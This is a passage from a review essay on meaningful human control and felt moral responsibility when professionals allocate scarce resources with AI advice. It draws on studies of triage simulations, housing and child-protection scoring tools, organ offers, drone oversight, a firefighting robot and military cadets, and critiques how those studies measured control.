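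Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is a weak measure of normative control because a team can follow guidelines by coincidence. They argue that sustained compliance is better evidence, especially if participants can explain their decisions. That helps rule out coincidence, but a reliable AI could also comply for years while its operator contributes nothing. A better test for the doctor would be to have the software propose an allocation that clearly breaches the guidelines and see whether she can notice and correct it in two minutes.

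### Why the moral-control score found nothing

After the round without AI, participants answered questions similar to those from 2021 about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority. The team then scored each decision against these answers. For a participant who answered that married patients should get priority, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0, and home −1.

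The averages were −0.02 for working alone, 0.12 for the advice design, −0.22 for divided work and −0.14 for the pre-instructed design. They did not differ significantly from one another or, taken together, from zero. Participants may have had no strong views on these factors, and the paper does not report how many said that none of them should count. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the questions, and would prefer to have people respond to concrete dilemmas or talk through their values.

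The scoring probably also contributed. The team wanted to know how participants would choose between patients with equal medical claims, but it applied the answers to every patient. If a married patient with mild symptoms goes home, the decision scores −1 for someone who favours married patients, even though that person may never have wanted to give a mildly ill patient a bed. Scoring only the cases in which two similarly ill patients compete for one bed would be better.

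The pre-instructed design offers a check on the score, because the team programmed that AI with the participant's own answers. As in 2021, the AI started from 1 to 3 points for the severity of symptoms. It then added a priority score between −1 and +1, the average of five values for fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status:

Triage score = severity + (sum of the five values) / 5

Patients with at least 3 points went to intensive care if a bed was free, those with at least 2 went to the ward, and everyone else went home. In the paper's example, a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. Two patients have moderate symptoms and low fitness. One, an unmarried male librarian aged 28, gets 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points and goes home. The other, a married female nurse aged 62, gets 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 points and goes to the ward. A participant's stated values could therefore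 change the AI's decisions considerably.

This design should therefore have produced a positive moral-control score for participants who had stated preferences, but the overall average was slightly negative. A measure that cannot detect people's values in the decisions of software programmed with those values is unlikely to detect them in people's own decisions, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether participants had moral control.

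The standard deviation published for the advice design also looks wrong. It measures how widely participants' scores spread around the average, and at 0.98 it is close to the maximum possible on a scale from −1 to +1. Almost every participant would have needed an average near −1 or +1, even though each decision to use the ward counts as 0. Either the table contains an error or the team did not calculate the score as described.

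### Alternatives to rating scales

In hindsight, Van den Bosch and colleagues also doubt that Likert scales suit this purpose. Participants rated each round after it had ended, so they had to remember how a decision had felt and whether moral concerns had crossed their minds. Asking during the task would avoid relying on memory but would interrupt the decisions. The team suggests recreating the situation, letting the participant decide again and then interviewing them, guided by prepared questions. They also propose using film clips or actors instead of patient cards, which may have been too abstract to make people feel what was at stake.

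These changes could bring back the experience more vividly, and the health professionals had already shown strong reactions to the pre-instructed design in interviews. But the changes would take far more time per participant, and a study of felt control needs more participants than this one had. Adding a direct statement about control to the existing questionnaire would take almost no extra time. Participants could rate "I could have changed who got this bed" for the same four patients whose decisions the team already showed again on screen.

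## How do professionals describe their authority over who gets scarce resources?

Professionals who allocate scarce resources with an algorithm's advice often say they have formal authority over who gets them but find it hard to use. In the Dutch simulations, people who disagreed with the AI's advice could send the patient elsewhere without having to justify it to anyone. In actual work, a manager may discourage professionals from rejecting a score, a procedure may require them to explain why they rejected it, or there may be no resources left to allocate.

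Evidence from allocation systems in use is scarce. Much of the detail comes from two studies of American systems, which cover only 17 operators, and neither system is in healthcare. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, spoke to four county workers who score homeless people for housing, as well as to staff of local non-profit organisations and people who were or had been homeless. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed 13 staff of a child-protection hotline, who decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. These decisions determine where investigators spend their limited time, although few families want an investigation in the way that a patient wants a bed.

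In healthcare, *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation* (Yüksel Elgin and Elgin, 2024) reports interviews with 23 professionals in Turkey. All were familiar with clinical AI, but the study did not require them to have used it for allocation. *Responsibility and decision-making authority in using clinical decision support systems* (Funer, Tinnemeyer and Zacharias, 2024) reports interviews with future doctors and nurses in Germany.

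| Study | Who answered | System | How they described authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yüksel Elgin and Elgin | 10 physicians, 6 nurses, 4 administrators, 3 medical ethicists | Clinical AI, not always used for allocation | AI should only advise, but nobody knows who answers for a mistake |
| Funer and colleagues | 27 medical students and trainee nurses | Imagined, from short case descriptions | Authority, responsibility and experience belong together |
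| Kuo and colleagues | 4 county workers, 5 service providers, 12 people with experience of homelessness | Housing score, in use for over two years | Workers often feel powerless when a score seems wrong |
| Kawakami and colleagues | 9 call screeners, 4 supervisors | Child-protection score, in use since 2016 | Staff reject scores because of what they know about the family |

### The final say as a principle

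Health professionals who talk about AI in general terms tend to state their authority as a principle. One of the ethicists in Turkey wanted a framework that defines AI as a support tool, not a replacement for clinical expertise. The report of the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* presents AI as an added member of the transplant team. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study about a diagnostic algorithm, ten of the 11 health professionals emphasised the physician's own part in the decision, which included discussing the findings with patients, comforting them and not following the algorithm blindly. The count of ten covers all these points together, so fewer may have insisted on independent judgement.

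Five of the 11 also expected residents or general practitioners to take over some of the cardiologists' work by relying on the algorithm. A less specialised human would then have the final say. The same could happen with intensive-care beds if a hospital used survival estimates to let a junior doctor make night-time decisions that a consultant used to make. Asking doctors whether "a human" should decide would not reveal this change.

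A service provider in the housing study thought the worker "should ultimately be responsible for the decision", and should first receive extensive training in how to weigh the score against intuition and what the client has said. This is a higher standard than just giving the worker the final say, which a hospital could do by adding a "confirm" button. The provider's standard makes responsibility depend on ability, as in the ordering that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose.

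Funer and colleagues found a similar connection among the German students and trainees, who closely related the responsibility they attributed to themselves, their authority to decide, and the need for professional experience. These interviewees seem to be the 15 medical students and 12 trainee nurses in *Impacts of Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2024). Their views are about imagined situations, and none of them had to choose between two patients. According to the interview guide published by Funer (2023), the interviewer presented case vignettes, one of them about navigation during surgery, and asked for first thoughts about the system.

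Experience may also make AI advice harder to accept. A surgeon in the Turkish study said that after twenty years of relying on clinical judgement, "it's not easy to suddenly start sharing that responsibility with an algorithm". A doctor in her first year might not have this difficulty, but she might lack the confidence to overrule the software. If both rated their control 3 out of 5, the surgeon's rating could reflect a loss of control, while the new doctor's could reflect inexperience. Researchers who compare professionals' ratings should therefore record how long each person made these decisions without AI.

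### Housing workers who may disagree but feel powerless

In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, the housing that becomes free can serve fewer than half of the people who are homeless. The county prioritises them with a system that the researchers call the Housing Allocation Algorithm, a pseudonym. An assessment has three steps:

1. A county worker checks that the applicant is eligible and presses a button.
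2. The software retrieves the applicant's records and predicts three events over the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency-room visits, at least one psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and at least one jail booking.
3. The software turns these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and the worker puts the applicant on the waiting lists for that score.

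A worker who thinks a score is too low to reflect an applicant's vulnerability can run an alternative assessment based on a questionnaire. The county also uses this assessment when it has less than 90 days of data on an applicant. In rare cases, workers can request that someone be prioritised as an exception. But the alternative assessment also produces a calculated score, and workers cannot set either score themselves.

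Workers said they were discouraged from using even these options. One said of the alternative assessment, "we're really not supposed to do that". The county's documents allow it, so a researcher who read only the documents would overlook that workers had learned not to use this authority, while one who relied only on interviews might not discover that they had it. Researchers need both sources to show that the obstacle is how managers apply the rules.

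The same worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3. The worker said, "I have to work really hard to be able to offer this person services." The man may have scored low because the software predicts hospital stays and jail bookings from official records, and people who avoid institutions leave few such records. A colleague pointed out that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". In this case, the worker's authority to help depended on extra effort, which a busy worker can make for only a few applicants.

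Some of the powerlessness workers describe comes from a shortage of places rather than from the algorithm. One worker, who has to tell applicants when their score qualifies them for nothing, said "we're both helpless in that situation". Another reported that some people with the highest score of 10 went into programmes with little support, because those had more places, and that some had traumatic experiences there. Even a perfectly accurate score could lead to the same results, because it would not create more homes or more places in the right programmes.

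Four workers from one outreach unit cannot show how common these experiences are. The researchers recruited them through their supervisor, which could have made them cautious about criticising the system. They criticised it anyway, which makes their complaints more credible, but workers with other views may not have volunteered.

### What an override costs

The child-protection staff use their override more freely. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in a Pennsylvania county, scores each report of maltreatment from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later enter foster care. A call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who does not want an investigation must go through an override process. Kawakami and colleagues call these scores "mandatory screen-in" scores.

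The county's Department of Human Services describes the arrangement more mildly in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The software preselects an investigation for high-risk reports. It preselects a decision not to investigate if the score is between 1 and 12 and all the children are at least seven years old. Supervisors may override either default and "do so regularly".

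Whether it is called a mandate or a default, the supervisor has the formal authority to decide, but rejecting a high score takes more effort than accepting it. Researchers watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six and a half minutes per decision. If an override took another five minutes, rejecting a high score would take nearly twice as long as accepting it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that the county's guidelines also strongly encouraged staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases. Kawakami and colleagues found that such organisational pressures and incentives affect how far staff rely on the score, whatever they think of the technology.

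Staff nevertheless reject some scores. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises earlier research in which workers reduced racial bias in the tool's predictions by overriding mistakes. The researchers who found this write in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that workers were responsible for the reduction whether or not they acted intentionally. Decision records can therefore show that people influenced the results, but not whether they felt free to do so.

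The word "regularly" is also hard to interpret without a rate. Even with one, frequent overrides could mean that supervisors feel free to disagree or that the scores are often poor, and rare overrides could mean that the scores are good or that overriding is too much trouble. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask supervisors about high-scoring cases in which they had doubts but let the default stand.

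Yüksel Elgin and Elgin report that health professionals in their study kept detailed notes of their reasons when they overrode an AI's suggestion, as one of several ways to maintain their autonomy. Such notes can protect a doctor if a family complains. But if a doctor must write a paragraph to give an older patient a bed against the software's advice, and nothing to accept the advice, anyone who investigates later will find reasons only for the rejections. A hospital could instead ask for one sentence explaining every decision, written after the emergency is over.

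Transplant surgeons may come under similar pressure without any AI. *It's not necessarily science based*, an interview study with British heart and lung transplant clinicians, mentions proposals for mandatory reviews of declined organ offers. If a hospital reviewed only declined offers, a surgeon unsure about an organ could avoid the review by accepting it. Such a policy might save usable organs, but it would also make declining harder. If the hospital then introduced an AI that recommended accepting most organs, surgeons might blame the AI for pressure that came largely from the review.

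### Knowing the family but not the tool

The hotline staff said they decide whether to override a score mainly based on the caller's allegations and the social context. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included the child's father. The call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and nothing else suggested immediate danger, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the allegations included worrying details about a visiting relative. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff chose to investigate.

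They also considered why someone had called. Several reports about one family can raise the score, but the cause may be two separated parents who keep reporting each other. Call screeners who have talked to the people involved can sometimes recognise this. Their authority rests partly on such knowledge, and they have good reason to use it, because the predictions are far from certain. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives the higher score to the right one of two cases:

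AUC = P(score of a child later placed in foster care > score of a child not placed)

*Better Together* (2025), a study of a similar tool in another county, cites an AUC of 0.72 for Allegheny County. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In roughly 28 of 100 pairs of one child who entered foster care and one who did not, the child who did not enter had the higher score, counting ties as half.

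Staff need to know whether a child is in danger now, while the tool estimates the risk of a later placement. A high score can therefore be statistically sound even when an investigation is unnecessary. Staff reject some scores because of this difference in aims, so counting every rejection as a human or machine error would be wrong.

Staff knew much less about the tool than about the families. Most could say little about how it worked or what data it used, even after years of working with it. The county had published documentation but deliberately gave staff minimal information so that they would not manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The housing workers faced the same restriction, and one said the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage".

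Hotline staff found their own ways to learn how the tool scored cases. They bet on what a score would be, and some calculated a score with and without a particular family member to compare the results. They also discussed puzzling scores in their open-plan office, although the procedure assigns only one screener and one supervisor to a case. With practice they often guessed correctly, but some scores still surprised them.

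This gap in their knowledge weakens their authority. A screener who knows that a parent has a criminal record cannot tell how much the record has already raised the score. She may count it twice by treating it as an additional danger, or leave it out by wrongly assuming that the score already reflects it. A doctor using survival estimates would have the same difficulty if she noticed that the older patient was frail but didn't know whether the software had included frailty.

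In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) offer a philosophical argument that fits these accounts. They argue that control over medical AI requires knowledge of the system and also depends on power relations between people and institutions. Doctors use the AI, but managers may decide whether and how they must use it. Time limits and uncertainty can further reduce clinicians' control, until they struggle to justify their decisions to patients. On this view, training the hotline staff to question scores would achieve little if managers withheld information the staff needed.

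Staff can also have some influence on a score before it appears. The score depends partly on the type of allegation, such as neglect or conflict between parent and child, which the screener selects. This choice is one of the few ways a screener's interpretation can change the score. One screener wanted more influence and suggested an option to remove individual factors and see what score the family would get without them. An interview limited to overrides would miss this earlier influence.

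Both American tools return little more than a number or a default. A language model could answer questions about its advice, which might address some of the staff's complaints. But a plausible answer may not describe how the model reached its recommendation, so staff could feel better informed without being any better at judging when to disagree.

### Blame, and the possibility of relief

Uncertainty about blame comes up repeatedly in healthcare. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports 22 interviews about clinical AI in general. Participants were reluctant to rely on AI without clear governance, documentation procedures and legal responsibility. Physicians in particular talked about their autonomy and the risk of being sued.

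Yüksel Elgin and Elgin's Turkish interviews deal more directly with allocation. An emergency physician asked who would be responsible if an AI-guided decision about resources turned out wrong: "am I still held responsible?" The paper quotes this concern twice and attributes the second quotation to "another" emergency physician, but both quotations have the same participant number, so they seem to come from one physician. The researchers also edited quotations for readability and sorted the answers into five themes chosen in advance, one of which was shifting roles and responsibilities. Their study is good evidence that professionals have this concern when asked about responsibility, but weaker evidence that they would raise it unprompted.

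The Turkish physician was asking about attributed responsibility. The prospect of blame can affect a decision regardless of how responsible the physician feels. Suppose the doctor with one free bed follows the software's recommendation and the older patient dies. The family may ask why she let software decide. If she rejects the recommendation and the younger patient dies, the hospital will have a record that she was advised otherwise. She may fear blame in both cases, but the second leaves clearer evidence against her. Fear of blame could therefore push her towards the recommendation, even though her formal authority stays the same. The Turkish physician's question was about blame for following a recommendation, so it doesn't show how strong that push is.

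Clear expressions of relief are harder to find. An AI could in principle ease the burden on a person who has to refuse someone a bed or a home, and participants in the Dutch experiment reported less moral load when the AI made every decision. However, the surgeon quoted earlier described sharing responsibility as a difficult adjustment. The hotline staff spoke about sharing hard decisions with one another, and one supervisor said they have a brief discussion "if we're struggling with something."

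Other people suspected that the relief would go to institutions. Homeless participants worried that the county might use its algorithm as an excuse to avoid slower but valuable investigations. One of the Turkish ethicists feared that hospitals could present rationing as "optimization". In both cases, the institution would avoid answering for a painful choice, but a frontline worker would still have to explain it to the person refused.

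Professionals may also be unwilling to admit relief, because it could sound like neglect of duty. An interviewer might get a more honest answer by asking a doctor which parts of the decision she would hand over and which she would keep. She might gladly give up calculating the chances of survival but want to tell the family herself. The question would also separate relief at having less work from relief at having less responsibility.

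### When a rule or a committee already decides

Many allocation decisions were never one person's to make. Before the county introduced its housing algorithm, workers already had to follow a rule, because a questionnaire produced the assessment. When they discussed the change, they talked about their influence over the rule. One service provider recalled that, at least once a year, they could discuss whether to add questions to the old questionnaire, and said, "We don't get that opportunity now." A few sessions about the algorithm took place before its launch, but workers and providers noticed no follow-up. County workers said some people in the county doubted that anyone without AI expertise could contribute anything useful.

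Ratings of individual decisions would not capture this loss. A worker might have had equally little say over each applicant's place on the waiting list before and after the change, yet have lost the chance to help decide what should count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that human reasons can enter a system through its rules. If so, the chance to revise those rules is a form of control, and researchers would have to ask about it separately, for example with the statement "People in my position can get the criteria changed".

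When a committee must decide unanimously, any member can block a decision but none can make one alone. Child-protection workers in the county that *Better Together* studied followed this rule, and they saw the algorithm's scores only in team meetings. A member who reports little control may be describing the rule. Another may report a lot of control because the group usually agrees with her, with or without the score. Whether a member could have stopped a decision and whether she could have brought about a different one are therefore separate questions.

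In Allegheny County, authority is divided by rank. A call screener can make a recommendation that differs from the score, but the supervisor may follow the score instead. The supervisor may also reject a recommendation that matches the score. Averaging screeners' and supervisors' ratings would combine responses from people whose authority already differed before the software was introduced.

Sometimes the available supply determines the decision. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports interviews with child-welfare staff about algorithms they used at work. Ten of the 20 participants discussed one tool's recommendations about how intensive a child's foster care should be, and one of the ten said that "that decision comes down to the availability of placements". If only one foster home is free, the caseworker's choice to accept or reject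 the recommendation makes no practical difference to the child.

Organ allocation combines a fixed rule with a good deal of discretion. *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* describes how, in the United States, the organisation that recovers an organ enters the donor's details in a national matching system, and a transplant hospital then accepts or declines the organ for its patient. The waiting list ranks candidates by priority, but a study found that kidney transplant centres frequently skip the highest-ranked candidates. The editorial *The Art and Science of Kidney Transplant Offer Evaluation* responds to that study.

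The editorial defends this practice on clinical grounds. A kidney with a doubtful biopsy may be a poor choice for someone at the top of the list, who will probably get a better offer soon. A kidney with several blood vessels is unsuitable for a patient with badly calcified arteries. The usual index of kidney quality does not include such details, and its accuracy is only 0.60 on a scale comparable to the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. An index of how long the recipient is likely to live scores 0.69. These points support leaving clinicians some discretion, but they don't show that every skipped candidate was skipped for a good reason.

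Judgement also plays a large part in decisions about other organs. *Machine Learning for Predicting 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation* describes accepting a liver as a subjective decision that the medical team bases partly on the organ's texture and colour. The British heart and lung interviews revealed inconsistencies between the people involved. A surgeon might feel fully in control of such a decision even when a colleague would have decided differently about the same organ.

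An AI could affect the surgeon's authority at two points. It could give advice once the offer arrives, which the surgeon could accept or reject. It could also predict beforehand which hospitals are likely to accept an organ, so that difficult kidneys reach a willing hospital sooner. If the allocation system began to skip hospitals that a model predicted would decline, surgeons there would keep their full right to decide on every offer they received. They might rate their control as high as before, since they would not know about the offers they had missed.

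## When do operators feel morally responsible for the outcome?

People who oversee an AI feel less responsible for a bad outcome when the system leaves them only one option. In the largest experiment on this question, people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Smaller studies suggest that people also feel less responsible when an AI takes over more of the thinking. Most of this evidence comes from simulations with volunteers or military cadets, and much of it depends on a single rating.

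### Overseeing a drone with fewer options

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. Late in each flight, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, an AI had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left four, two or one.

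The AI was simulated, and in the first nine rounds it always left the correct action available. In the tenth round every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a bad outcome to judge. Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also rated similar statements about the system and its developer, and responded to further items about cause, knowledge, control, blame and punishment.

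Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The groups with two, four and six did not differ significantly. The team planned the sample to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect across the four groups, so this null result is more informative than the one from 19 people in the triage experiment. The team could still have missed a small difference between two actions and six.

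Faas and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all participants' ratings together and checks whether some groups rank consistently higher. Its result, H, also shows how much the number of options mattered:

Share of variation in ranks explained by group = H / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of participants, 274. The table applies this formula to the published results.

| Measure | H | Share explained |
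|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Having been able to foresee or understand the crash | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |
| Accuracy of decisions in the first nine rounds | 128.88 | 47% |

The number of options strongly affected how responsible people felt, but had a much smaller effect on how responsible they thought the AI was. The paper's abstract states that judgements about the AI did not change between the groups, but its results section reports a significant difference between one option and six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. People who felt less responsible therefore do not seem to have assigned much more responsibility to the AI or the developer.

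The participants also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, which fits the causal and epistemic conditions for responsibility. However, they probably had little experience with drones, and nothing real was at stake. A professional whose licence depends on the result might feel responsible even with only one button.

### Better decisions or a sense of responsibility

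The group with one selectable action also made the fastest and most accurate decisions. Their accuracy was due to the AI, because the only action available in each of the first nine rounds was correct. Participants could do worse in those rounds only by rejecting that action or running out of time.

Faas and colleagues see a trade-off in restricting operators' choices. It can prevent accidents, but it can also undermine one reason for having a human overseer, which is that somebody takes moral responsibility. They suggest that designers can remove ineffective options as long as a meaningful choice remains, since people with two actions felt no less responsible than people with six.

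Their results give designers little reason to do so, though. When the AI cut six actions to four or two, felt responsibility stayed intact, but accuracy did not improve significantly. The simulated AI removed the least suitable actions first, and participants may have been able to rule those out themselves. In this experiment, decisions improved only under the restriction that left people almost nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all in such cases.

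Every group could reject all the actions, but people rarely did, and rejecting them did not resolve the drone's situation. There were 50 rejections according to the results section, or 44 according to the discussion, out of about 2,800 decisions. An overseer whose override button leaves the drone to crash has formal authority but no practical ability to change the outcome.

### Pseudo-choice

If a second option is enough to make people feel responsible, a designer could add one that no sensible person would take. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. Suppose a doctor has one free intensive-care bed, and the software lets her either give it to the younger of two patients or leave it empty. She gives it to the younger patient. She may feel that she made the decision, and the hospital's records will show that she chose between two options, but she could not have given the bed to the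 older patient.

Sarah Sterz, who co-wrote the study, argued in earlier work with other colleagues that oversight based on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible, and should not satisfy the EU AI Act. Faas and colleagues think their findings support this view because participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

More worryingly, the tenth round comes close to demonstrating that a pseudo-choice, one that looks meaningful but doesn't affect the outcome, can make people feel responsible. Every action in that round crashed the drone, so people with six actions could do no more to prevent the crash than people with one. But some of the six actions seemed plausible, and the people who had them felt much more responsible for the crash.

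Earlier crashes are another possible explanation. The groups with several actions made more mistakes in the first nine rounds, so most of their members had probably crashed the drone before. The phrase "the crash of the drone" does not specify which crash, and some people may have been thinking of one they could have prevented. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give every group the same number of earlier crashes and ask explicitly about the last one. They could also include a group with one sensible action and one absurd one. If that group felt as responsible as people with two sensible actions, a high responsibility rating would not be evidence that an interface offers a real choice.

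### Taking decisions back from a firefighting robot

Operators sometimes have to claim responsibility for a decision that the AI would otherwise make. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) studied this in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, where 72 participants searched a burning building with a robot in a computer simulation. The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, made the less sensitive ones itself and handed the others to the participant. The participant could always take over a decision or return it to the robot.

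The robot calculated moral sensitivity from formulas based on firefighters' advice and a survey of 54 people. The formula for sending firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim was:

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91L − 0.48D

R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. L is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Each is 0 otherwise. With 40 minutes left, a dangerous temperature and a victim far from the source, M is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47.

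Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous one handed over decisions with a score above 3.5, so it would leave this rescue to the participant. The more autonomous one handed over only those above 5.0, so it would decide whether to risk the firefighters' lives. In the survey, people became uncomfortable with a machine making the decision once the score reached about 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues therefore thought participants should take back decisions like this one from the more autonomous robot.

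With the more autonomous robot, participants took back an average of only 27 per cent of the decisions that scored 4.2 or more, perhaps partly because many had not noticed how much the robot was deciding. It kept about 81 per cent of the decisions, compared with 29 per cent for the less autonomous version, but only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot.

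Participants also saw one of three explanations for how the robot allocated decisions. All three stated the options and the estimated moral sensitivity. The second added how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the estimate, and the third added possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took more decisions back, especially highly sensitive ones when they worked with the more autonomous robot.

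The type of explanation had a modest effect on what participants did, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The test behind this figure treated roughly 1,900 decisions as independent, although only 72 people made them. A separate analysis of how often each person overrode the robot still found a significant effect, so the result does not depend on that assumption.

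Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when the robot explains potential consequences. This phrase describes their behaviour better than their feelings, because someone may take a decision back from the robot out of a sense of duty or because the list of consequences makes the robot look unreliable. Both reasons came up in interviews with 22 participants. Participants who had seen the consequences mentioned human control and responsibility five times, those who had seen the features' contributions mentioned it four times, and those who had seen neither never did. These numbers are too small to show which motive was more common.

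The experiment included two ratings of responsibility, but they are hard to use. Participants rated how morally responsible they held themselves and how responsible they held the robot, and the team averaged the two. The team's description of the calculation does not mention reversing the second rating. Without that step, a participant who rates herself 7 and the robot 1 gets the same average as one who rates herself 1 and the robot 7.

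This average then became one of five parts of a score for meaningful human control. The other four were experienced control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, and appropriate interventions. The team converted each part to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest as the final score:

Control score = min(experienced control, awareness, understanding, interventions, responsibility)

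Taking the minimum makes sense if control is only as strong as its weakest part. A doctor who understands the software perfectly but has no time to intervene should not get a good score. But responsibility then affects the score only when it is the lowest of the five, which happened in about 12 per cent of cases. The score averaged 51 per cent with the less autonomous robot and 47 per cent with the more autonomous one. That difference was significant, but it does not show that people felt more responsible with the less autonomous robot.

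### Advice to cadets in a simulated battle

Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue combined a direct measure of felt responsibility with an indirect measure of agency in their pilot study, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. In the study, 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators and decided whether to attack an enemy shown on a grid.

In the morally difficult cases, an attack would eliminate the enemy but might also kill 10, 20 or 30 allied soldiers, with a probability between 10 and 50 per cent. If the cadet did not attack, the enemy would kill five. The option with the lower expected loss therefore depended on a simple comparison:

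Expected loss from attacking = probability of hitting allies × number of allies at risk

With 20 allies at a risk of 20 per cent, the expected loss is four, so attacking loses fewer lives on average than holding fire. At 30 per cent, the expected loss rises to six, so holding fire is better.

The cadets did this task under three conditions. In the first, the system only marked the area at risk around the enemy. In the second, it also showed the level of risk to allies on a coloured scale. In the third, it recommended whether to attack. After each condition, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

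Cadets' average felt responsibility was 84 with basic assistance, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with recommendations, so even with recommendations they felt more responsible than not on average. Ratings were significantly lower with either kind of additional support than with basic assistance, but did not differ significantly between the two.

Cadets felt clearly less responsible when they received recommendations, although the quality of their decisions barely changed. They chose the option with the lower expected loss 94 per cent of the time with basic assistance and 96 per cent with recommendations, which was not a significant difference. They also felt less responsible with the risk scale, even though it did not tell them what to do. Showing a doctor survival figures without a recommendation might therefore also reduce her sense of responsibility.

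The indirect measure was intentional binding, in which a shorter perceived delay between an action and its effect counts as a sign of more agency. In the cadets' task it worked as follows:

1. The cadet confirmed the decision by pressing a key.
2. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later.
3. The cadet estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds.
4. The team subtracted the estimates from the average real delay, 500 milliseconds.

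Binding = 500 − average estimated delay

Binding averaged 119 milliseconds in the morally difficult cases and about 146 in the easy ones, where there was no enemy or no ally at risk. The team had expected the opposite because an earlier study had found more agency in moral situations. Most importantly for felt responsibility, binding did not differ significantly between the three kinds of support.

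The two measures therefore gave different results. Salatino and colleagues argue for binding partly because people may give socially desirable answers when asked about responsibility. That bias would not easily explain the fall in the ratings, because a future officer has little to gain by admitting to less responsibility when a machine helps. The team suggests instead that the measures reflect different processes and that explicit ratings depend more on context.

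A simple explanation is that the cadets pressed the same key and heard the same tone however much help they had. The support affected how they reached a decision, while binding concerned the key press and the tone. A person could feel fully in charge of pressing the key but much less responsible for deciding to press it. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) ties the measure more closely to a moral outcome. In that experiment, officer cadets chose whether to obey an order, and the tone sounded at the moment another person did or did not receive an electric shock.

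Findings from other military studies differ on how much AI advice changes moral decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American cadets a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians, after the cadets had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, about half changed their answer, with almost identical shares for robot (20 of 41) and human advisers (10 of 21). Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians. Every cadet received advice, so some of these changes may have come just from being asked again. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulated experiments in which AI input made no detectable difference to people's choices, apparently because they trusted their own perception. In the Belgian task, the numbers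 were easy to compare, which may also have limited how much the recommendation could change people's choices.

### Accepting responsibility for an AI's mistake

Professionals sometimes say in advance that they would take responsibility for an AI's errors. *From resistance to reliance* (2026) reports interviews with 18 radiologists about AI that helps read medical images. Nine were willing to take full responsibility for AI-related errors, and four were uncertain. Another four thought developers or producers should be accountable, particularly when an AI works without human supervision.

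A radiologist who says she will take responsibility for an error may mean that she will explain it to the patient, accept a legal claim, or feel that she has failed. She is also talking about an error that has not happened. After missing a tumour, she might feel worse than she expected, or she might feel less responsible because the AI had marked the scan as normal and she had 40 more to read.

Knowing the outcome can affect how responsible people say they feel. Suppose two doctors each give their only bed to the younger of two patients, for the same reasons. One doctor's older patient recovers on the ward, and the other's dies. The decisions were equally good or bad, but the doctor whose patient died may well feel more responsible. The drone experiment cannot show how large this effect is, because every participant rated a crash. Researchers could give professionals identical cases and advice,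 and vary only the reported patient outcome. They could also ask for a rating before and after revealing the outcome.

### How observers divide responsibility

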